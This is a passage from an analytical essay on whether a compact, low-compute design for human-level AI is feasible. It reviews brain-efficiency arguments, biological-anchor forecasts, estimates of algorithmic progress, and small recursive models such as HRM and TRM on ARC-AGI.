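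The solutions that recur across animals may only reflect what cells can build. Davidson and Houlden list several constraints that animal brains share but computers don't have. Signals cross the brain slowly. The brain can't reuse one set of connection strengths in many places, as transformers do. And each synapse adjusts using only what happens nearby, while training a neural network can use an error at the output to adjust every parameter. Computers have other limits, especially in moving data to and from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together. Because the limits differ, the best design for a chip could be quite different from that of the brain.

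One commenter under Cannell's post asked how Einstein could do so much more science than an average person without any more FLOP. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates the difference, and that if the brain's design had much room for improvement, at least a few of the 100 billion people who have ever lived should have been ten times as able as John von Neumann. Another commenter pointed out that if all brains are close to efficient, humans still far surpassed chimpanzees, so efficiency can't rule out AI doing the same to humans. Cannell treats the human leap as a one-time change caused by language and culture. That is possible, but the claim that no similar leap will follow is an assertion that no longer rests on efficiency.

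Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on current chips would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, Byrnes's gaming card would not be enough, but a design could still work with a thousand times less compute than GPT-6 Astra.

### How much room there might be above the brain

Forethought, a research group, needed an estimate of how far software is from its limits for its model of how fast AI could improve itself. Davidson and Houlden start with an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers and assume that it takes 10^28 FLOP to train. That is 10,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, or four orders of magnitude more. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude. The assumed 10^28 FLOP is ten times what GPT-6 Astra took to train. If such an AI takes less compute to train, the gap to human learning shrinks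 accordingly.

They then ask how much better than human learning software could become, and multiply seven factors:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | A scaling law for language models |
| Learning only what the job requires | 3 to 10 times | The hours that experts spend on relevant study |
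| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | Guesswork, from how much good teachers help |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guesswork |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times | Guesswork, from differences between people |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Guesswork |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times | Guesswork |

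Together these give 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden thought the top end was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. One reason they give for doubting it is that the largest gain in training efficiency Epoch AI has measured is about two factors of ten.

Only the first row has a proper calculation behind it. In 2022 DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla scaling law. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla law, that is far too little data for so many synapses, and a much smaller network with more data could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less compute.

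This can't be literally true. Dividing 10^24 by 30,000 gives about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, close to the 1.8 × 10^19 that Parekh gives for GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, which struggled to write a coherent page. The brain evidently follows a different law. That law might have the same shape as Chinchilla's but a much better starting point, in which case a large gain could still be available. Nobody has measured it, though, and Davidson and Houlden themselves say that the brain's best balance could be completely different.

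They mean their range as room for making AI more capable with a fixed amount of compute, not for reducing the compute that human-level AI needs. If it meant the latter, ten factors of ten below the compute of a human lifetime would be 10^14 FLOP, and a gaming card could train a human-level mind in one second. A compact design depends on how far the compute needed for a given ability can fall, and the table gives much less guidance on that.

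### What happened to a forecast built on the brain

An existing example shows that something is possible, but not when anyone will build it. Byrnes mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have used decades before they did. Carlsmith says repeatedly that the right software "may be very hard to create", and that his numbers do not imply that human-level AI will come soon.

In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra still used the brain to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Her "biological anchors" forecast estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI and when somebody could afford it. Scott Alexander describes one of her main methods in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra assumed that the AI would run at about the brain's speed and that each parameter would account for about 10 FLOP, so it would have about 10^15 parameters. Scaling laws from existing neural networks then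 implied that training would take H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the horizon, or how long the system has to wait to find out whether an action worked. It is small for playing a slot machine and very large for starting a company.

Even with H set to 1, this estimate is 10^30 FLOP, a million times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, although both figures start from roughly the same brain speed. The lifetime figure applies if AI learns as efficiently as people do, and the larger one if it learns like the neural networks of 2020. Evidence from the brain can't settle which assumption is right. Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP by 2022 without producing anything close to a human-level worker. But by early 2026 models were handling tasks that take people hours, and the largest known training runs had still used less than a thousandth of 10^30 FLOP.

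Cotra averaged five such anchors. One was the total computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution, more than 90% of it by nematodes, which are tiny worms. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s. In his reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says that this date no longer looks plausible, but he defends the anchors. He argues that the extreme ones cancelled out and that the most sensible one alone gives nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a method that puts real weight on nematodes deserves little trust even in the middle of its range. The objection has merit, because an average of anchors many factors of ten apart can land near the right answer by luck, and Alexander concedes that he can't tell whether this one did.

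Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach at the time, partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such shift has happened. The reply counts test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. That seems generous, since the technique makes large trained networks more useful rather than replacing them.

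Alexander attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with the brain. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. With compute and algorithms combined, she expected AI's effective resources to grow 3.6 times a year, and they grew 10.7 times. Alexander says the forecast required these resources to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate. Cotra had taken her figure largely from a single study of image-recognition networks, and had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had thought about least.

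## How much algorithms have improved, and where the gains came from

Algorithmic progress, which Cotra underestimated, could in principle lead to a compact design without a sudden discovery if ordinary research keeps reducing the compute that a given ability needs. One gaming graphics card can do about 10^21 FLOP in four months, so training a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP on it in that time would require a 100,000-fold reduction. That would take five years if the required compute falls tenfold each year, ten or eleven if it falls threefold each year, and well over a century at 9% a year. Published estimates support all three rates, partly because they measure different things.

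Most of them use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an older method needs to match a newer one. If the new method reaches some level of performance with 100 units of compute and the old one needs 300, the gain is 3.

### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on standard test passages such as Wikipedia articles. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

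L = A / (N · e^(gt))^α + B / (D · e^(ht))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the date in years. The rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective are g and h, and the other letters are constants. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell almost threefold a year.

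Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, which later work usually starts from. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warn that their work is not compelling evidence that using every modern method would let extremely small models match much larger ones. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they credit that growth with 60% to 95% of the improvement.

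A simpler approach is to track the model that used the least compute at each level of ability. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes gave a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, and the median gave a 16-fold fall. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

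Several differences make this figure higher than the older one. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher's scores also reflect later training. Scher also measured how fast others match a level of performance already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because they can train on the stronger model's answers. Developers may also aim their training at the benchmarks. And because the method picks the model with the least compute each time, underestimating a model's compute makes the trend steeper.

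Each line is based on only a few models, so the results can be absurd. One of Scher's lines falls 30,000-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the reduction would be 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the same method to check a statistical estimate and got anything from 2 to 400 times a year. The result also depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to recognise 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% it halved every three weeks. The first system to reach a hard level is often wasteful, which makes the next ones look very efficient.

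The statistical approach has a different weakness, which is that Ho and colleagues assumed every lab's methods were equally good in any given year. This is plainly false, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how it can distort the estimate. Labs with poor methods might make up for them by using more data, in which case the fit would attribute too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the error is reversed. In simulations where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, Whitfill's estimates were 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

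To judge the size of the problem, Whitfill compared estimates of the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as data increases. It was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be nine times too high. Taken literally, that correction would reduce an almost threefold gain each year to about 12%. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

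Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper. After reviewing all the estimates, he still guesses that the required compute falls about tenfold a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used similar training compute but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. That improvement works out to a two- to fivefold gain a year.

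Ho finds one implication of his own estimate hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. If the gain is real, most of it must have come from something other than a succession of new algorithms.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing improvements. They have since revised the paper and changed some of its numbers. They began with ablations, removing one modern feature at a time and measuring how much more compute the network then needed. Their test network was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

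| Feature | What changed | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | The formula each unit applies to its input | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | How the network keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Rescaling signals before each step, not after it | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05 |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns errors into adjustments | 1.67 (1.87 in the first version) |

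Improvements like these are worth even less in combination. When the team put 2017-style versions of four features back into a modern transformer, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, much smaller than the 3.55-fold loss predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. All their ablations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. That would put the total gain under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

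Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest when they varied the size of the training run. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at a loss the transformer reached with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26-fold at a lower loss that took it about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The revised figures are 7.9-fold and 29-fold.

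A little algebra explains why the gain grows. Some loss remains however long training lasts, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the rest falls as a power of compute, with the old method using compute C and the new one using C′:

old: L = A · C^(−a)

new: L = B · C′^(−b)

For the two to perform equally well, A · C^(−a) must equal B · C′^(−b), so C′ is proportional to C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C/C′, which is therefore proportional to

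C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, meaning the new method's loss falls faster, the gain grows with scale.

The experiments gave a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the transformer, so the exponent is about 0.28. The formula fits the first version's measurements well. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP at the higher loss and about 7.8 × 10^17 at the lower one, which is 26 times the transformer's 3 × 10^16. The LSTM's compute therefore rose by a factor of 124, and by the formula the gain should rise by a factor of 124^0.28, or about 3.9. The measured gain rose from 6.3 to 26, a factor of about 4.1.

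That calculation uses the LSTM's compute. Developers are more interested in the transformer's compute, for which the exponent is b/a − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute then multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Going from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP would raise the gain from 7.9 to about 10,000 with no change to the algorithm.

The paper identifies one other change whose benefit depended strongly on scale, the switch to the Chinchilla law. OpenAI had earlier recommended putting most extra compute into more parameters, while the Chinchilla law splits it about evenly between parameters and data. The switch makes little difference at around 10^20 FLOP but gives roughly a tenfold gain in the largest runs the paper considers.

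The revised paper accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. In the first version, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction together contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that remaining gain into a growth rate of about 9% a year, a tenth of the usual estimate.

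When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, developers train ever larger versions of a single modern transformer design without inventing anything new. The design's efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, while its advantage over a plainer transformer stays at twofold, and both measurements are correct.

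The totals are not very reliable, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to training runs of 10^23 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest transformer runs and six beyond their largest LSTM runs. They estimate that if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the 3,360-fold total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also have done better with other settings. For years researchers thought that one simple optimiser was hopeless for transformers, until somebody found settings that made it work almost as well as the alternatives, and few people have put similar effort into large LSTMs. Earlier studies disagree about whether transformers improve faster with scale. One on speech recognition also found that they do, but another that mixed LSTM and transformer parts found little difference.

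Even so, the direction is plausible, and other designs show the same pattern. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with at most a twofold gain at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, which found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute, but the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so the two estimates can't both be right.

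Forethought also estimates what would have happened if nobody had scaled up. On the first version's figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept pace with the largest runs, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. If this is right, AI systems improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips would gain less than past trends suggest, and a legal cap on training compute would stay effective for longer.

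### Better data and larger teachers

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the puzzle comes from the word "algorithmic". In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, which he attributes to training data. Llama 2 was trained on mostly unfiltered web pages, while Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

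Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data. Patel and Han did nearly this in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, and switching recipes over the same period gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a 15-fold gain over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

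Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text along with the good. Forethought cites a study that similarly found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The gain from cleaner data may therefore shrink with scale, unlike the gain from transformers. Patel and Han also think their figure of 3.7 understates the gain from the recipes, because much architectural work went into keeping very large runs from breaking down, and that work saves nothing in a small run.

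Better data and scale-dependent algorithms conflict less as explanations for the gains than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, and data chosen to improve mathematics or coding has little effect on that loss. One of their co-authors, commenting under Millidge's post, says they never claimed that data fills the gap left in their accounts, and that their measure misses many important innovations. On benchmarks, where data matters more, Ho also leans towards data as the explanation for recent gains, because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

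Some of the most striking reductions in training compute come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example described by Ho, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute. But compute estimates usually leave out the larger model's training. Distillation also can't produce abilities beyond those of the larger model. A distilled model needs little compute because someone else has already trained a scaled network, so it is not a compact design.

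The progress of small models is hard to interpret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The least compute needed to score just above guessing on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Methods that spread through the whole field accounted for only a 7.5-fold gain. The rest came from particular companies' practices, which can include using private data and larger models as teachers, and from differences specific to individual models. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

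At the top of the range, however, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Their data end in March 2025, before developers had put much effort into the later stage of training that now drives progress in coding and mathematics. But for those two years, at least, efficiency gains mostly reduced the compute needed for modest abilities, while the best results still required the largest training runs.

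### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Byrnes, who expects a compact design to replace LLMs, nevertheless argues that LLM algorithms have improved little. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that the core learning algorithm has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, leaving aside the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He sorts the rest of the progress into four groups:

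- ways of handling much longer texts, which he considers important but can't put a number on;
- engineering that fits the software to particular chips, which has a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip;
- better data, including distillation;
- changes such as training on human feedback, which make models more useful but are hard to express as a saving in compute.

He tests this account on nanochat, a small open-source language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat takes three hours on eight modern chips and costs $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

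The 600-fold drop in training cost from GPT-2 to nanochat looks like the fast trend of Ho and colleagues, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for the learning algorithm, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and says he did not check them closely. The data factor reflects a change in training text, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to for GPT-2 to carefully selected educational text for nanochat. On his split, the learning algorithm improved by about 26% a year.

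Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of capacity, buys more of them, and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may count a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while outsiders count the same improvement as growth in compute. One commenter collected measurements that support him. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in a 2019 project and between 38% and 55% in projects from 2022 to 2025. Byrnes admits that he has never trained an LLM and that Amodei knows far more about it.

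Other commenters think he has gone too far. One listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a new optimiser called Muon that may alone be worth a twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these came after mid-2023, when the period they studied ends. Another commenter noted that experiments on tiny networks could easily miss gains that appear only in larger ones. A reader of Millidge's post pointed to a project in which volunteers train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible and have achieved about a tenfold improvement with largely standard techniques. These objections make it likely that the 9% figure is too low, even for small runs, but they don't show that algorithms alone produce a tenfold gain each year.

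### What the record implies for a compact design

Much of this counts against compact designs. The largest algorithmic gain on record mostly benefited large runs, and was only about eightfold at 10^15 FLOP. Small models improved faster than that, but largely through better data and help from bigger models. Thousands of academics have only a few chips each, so they have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Ho thinks big gains without more compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them by now.

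However, nearly all of the evidence comes from one family of methods. All the models in these studies are neural networks and, apart from a few that learned to recognise images or speech, they learned by predicting text. Even the LSTM is a close relative of the transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms favour large runs partly because compute kept growing, which gave researchers good reason to look for methods that would work well at the next scale. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for methods suited to small runs instead. If so, the pattern reflects which methods researchers looked for as well as which ones exist. Forethought concludes more generally that if each scale opens up a new set of possible algorithms, the number found so far is a poor guide to how many remain.

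An improvement that favours large runs can also help compact designs, because a steeper curve means that the new method reaches a high level of ability with far less compute than the old one. Suppose a successor beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beat the LSTM, with the same exponents. By the formula above, it could match a transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP while using about 5,000 times less, or roughly 2 × 10^22. A thousand graphics chips at 10^14 FLOP per second would need about two days for that, and a single chip would need six years. This extends the measured pattern over many more factors of ten than Gundlach and colleagues did, so it is only an illustration. Such a design would be compact, but in a very small experiment it would look only about eight times better than a transformer.

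Ho and colleagues note that older designs can beat transformers in small training runs, so a researcher with a tiny budget might have rejected the transformer. A search that relies on small tests could miss a better successor for the same reason.

Changes of that size are rare, though. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, moving from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.093. The later improvements they tested, combined, raised it only from 0.089 to 0.093. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that refining the transformer will not lead to a compact design, but much weaker evidence about whether a different learning algorithm could.

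## Small systems tested against large ones

Measurements of past language models are weak evidence of what a differently built small system could do. A few groups have built such systems and run them on the same tests as large models. In 2025, two tiny networks beat several leading language models on a set of visual puzzles, and many people took this as a sign that small designs were coming back.

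The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none needs language or factual knowledge, so a small learner should do relatively well. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

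### How the two networks work

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has about 27 million parameters, some 6,500 times fewer than GPT-3. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on slower timescales than others. HRM has a fast module and a slow module, both small transformers, and each keeps a working state made of numbers. On ARC puzzles, one pass goes like this:

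1. An input layer turns the grid into numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using x and the slow module's state.
3. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3, and an output layer then turns the slow state into an answer grid.

The model then makes another pass from the states it has just reached, up to a total of 16 passes. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters. To save memory, it traces errors back through only the last update of each module. The 16 passes amount to a network 384 layers deep, although the model stores only eight layers.

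Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, thought much of this was unnecessary. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes, has a single network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It keeps the question x, its current answer y and a scratchpad z, and runs

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

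It does this three times per pass, for up to 16 passes. Training traces errors back through the whole last repetition. That change alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4% on very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 training examples. HRM scored 55%, although its paper's abstract describes its performance on such puzzles as nearly perfect.

Bigger versions of TRM did worse. Sudoku accuracy fell to 79.5% with four layers instead of two, probably because a larger network memorises a thousand examples more easily than it finds the rule behind them. TRM's small size is therefore partly an adaptation to scarce data.

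The table's 2025 scores come from Jolicoeur-Martineau, and its 2026 scores come from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million parameters (2025) | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters (2025) | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.0% | 4.9% |
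| Grok 4 (2025) | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% |

TRM beat models about 100,000 times its size on the ARC-AGI benchmark, but Grok 4 already scored well above it. A year later, the large models scored close to the maximum on both versions of the benchmark, and even Anthropic's small, cheap model scored about eight times as high as TRM on the harder version, ARC-AGI-2.

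### Which parts did the work

ARC Prize tested HRM's components to find out why it did so well. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 on hidden puzzles, somewhat below its public scores. The brain-inspired fast and slow modules contributed little, since the score fell by only about five percentage points when the testers replaced them with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which nobody had tuned for the task.

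Repeated passes mattered much more. A second pass added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass score. Most of this benefit came from using repeated passes during training. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

The testers also found that HRM learned mostly from the test's own puzzles. Its training data included the example pairs, but not the answers, for the 400 puzzles it would later face. When the testers removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Training on the examples is legitimate, since any solver may study them. But a person works out an ARC puzzle's rule from the examples on the spot, while HRM has to be trained on them first. When it answers, its input is only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it must already have learned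 what that label means.

TRM has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy of TRM that scored 40%, and its score dropped to zero when they gave it the wrong labels. The 40% also depended on making 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and taking a majority vote over the answers. With one attempt on the original grid, the model scored 29%. The first of its four rounds of recursion already gave 38%, so the later rounds added very little at test time. The team tested only one trained copy, and a harder task might need more rounds.

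Those labels also make the parameter count misleading. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave every altered version of every puzzle its own label of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 versions of each, the labels add as many as 490 million numbers to the 7 million in the network.

TRM also took a lot of computation to train, so having few parameters doesn't make it a compact design. Its ARC run took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can each do about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it used up to 10^21 FLOP. A gaming card can do about that much in four months. It is only 300 times less than GPT-3's training used, though TRM can only fill in coloured grids. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that TRM's training was well over the computing limit for that year's ARC competition.

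Two other systems are better evidence that this kind of learning can take little compute. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming card. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 with perhaps a thousandth of the compute, and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like TRM, it trained on the test puzzles' examples. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and learns each puzzle separately, with no other training data. It looks for the shortest description that accounts for the examples, which makes it a practical relative of Solomonoff's method. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card.

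The 2025 result was real, but it doesn't point to a new core algorithm, because an ordinary transformer can match it if it trains on the right puzzles with enough variations. Researchers have kept refining the recursive designs anyway. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) presents one with 2 million parameters, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes half a dozen other variants.

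### From puzzles to language

In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the more important experiment of applying their HRM design to something broader. They trained a language model with a billion parameters in 46 hours on 16 H100 chips, for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Meta's Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, scored 58.0% and 77.7% with about 160 times as much training compute. Across the whole comparison, the other models used between 96 and 432 times as much compute as the HRM model.

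Most of that saving did not come from HRM. The paper includes a series of runs that all used the same amount of compute:

| Model and training method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that predicts every word | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Same transformer, trained only to predict answers and able to read the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM with the same training method | 60.7% | 84.5% |

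The improved training method accounts for more of the gain than the new architecture does on both tests. Even the plain transformer in the second row comes fairly close to Llama 3.2 with a tiny fraction of the compute, which suggests that much of its performance comes from the training data.

Llama's developers trained it on trillions of words of general text. Wang and colleagues used only questions or instructions paired with answers, including a large public collection called FLAN that has practice questions from several of the same tests. They checked whether exact test questions had leaked into the training data and found little sign that this had raised the scores. But training on similar questions can raise a model's score even when the exact test questions are absent. Larger models also produced some of the training text, such as rewritten Wikipedia articles and solutions to mathematics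 problems. As with distillation, the compute figures leave out the compute used to train those larger models.

HRM's own advantage of roughly eight to nine points for the same compute still looks worthwhile, but it is unclear whether it grows or shrinks with scale. The largest HRM in the paper has a billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues leave bigger ones to future work. TRM's simplification, which had helped so much on puzzles at 7 million parameters, did badly at a billion, where the model was unstable in training and scored 67.6% on GSM8K.

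The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests learning from little text more directly. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by the age of ten, or on 10 million in a stricter category. Many of the tests concern grammar, such as whether the model assigns a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps". The best entries learn grammar well, and on some tests they have beaten models trained on thousands of times more text. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, is a single network trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

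But the organisers also found that year that scores rose strongly with the compute an entrant used. Some teams trained on the same text hundreds of times, and from 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes. Researchers at Stanford also found in 2025 that more compute could make up for less text. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, set no limit on compute, and combined several heavily regularised networks, whose training discourages memorising. They estimated that this could match a standard method given about five times as much text. Results like these bring language models closer to learning from as few words as a child does, but they do it by using more compute per word, which a compact design could not do. And a model that has learned grammar from 100 million words is still very far from a ten-year-old in everything else.

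### Programs in place of hidden reasoning

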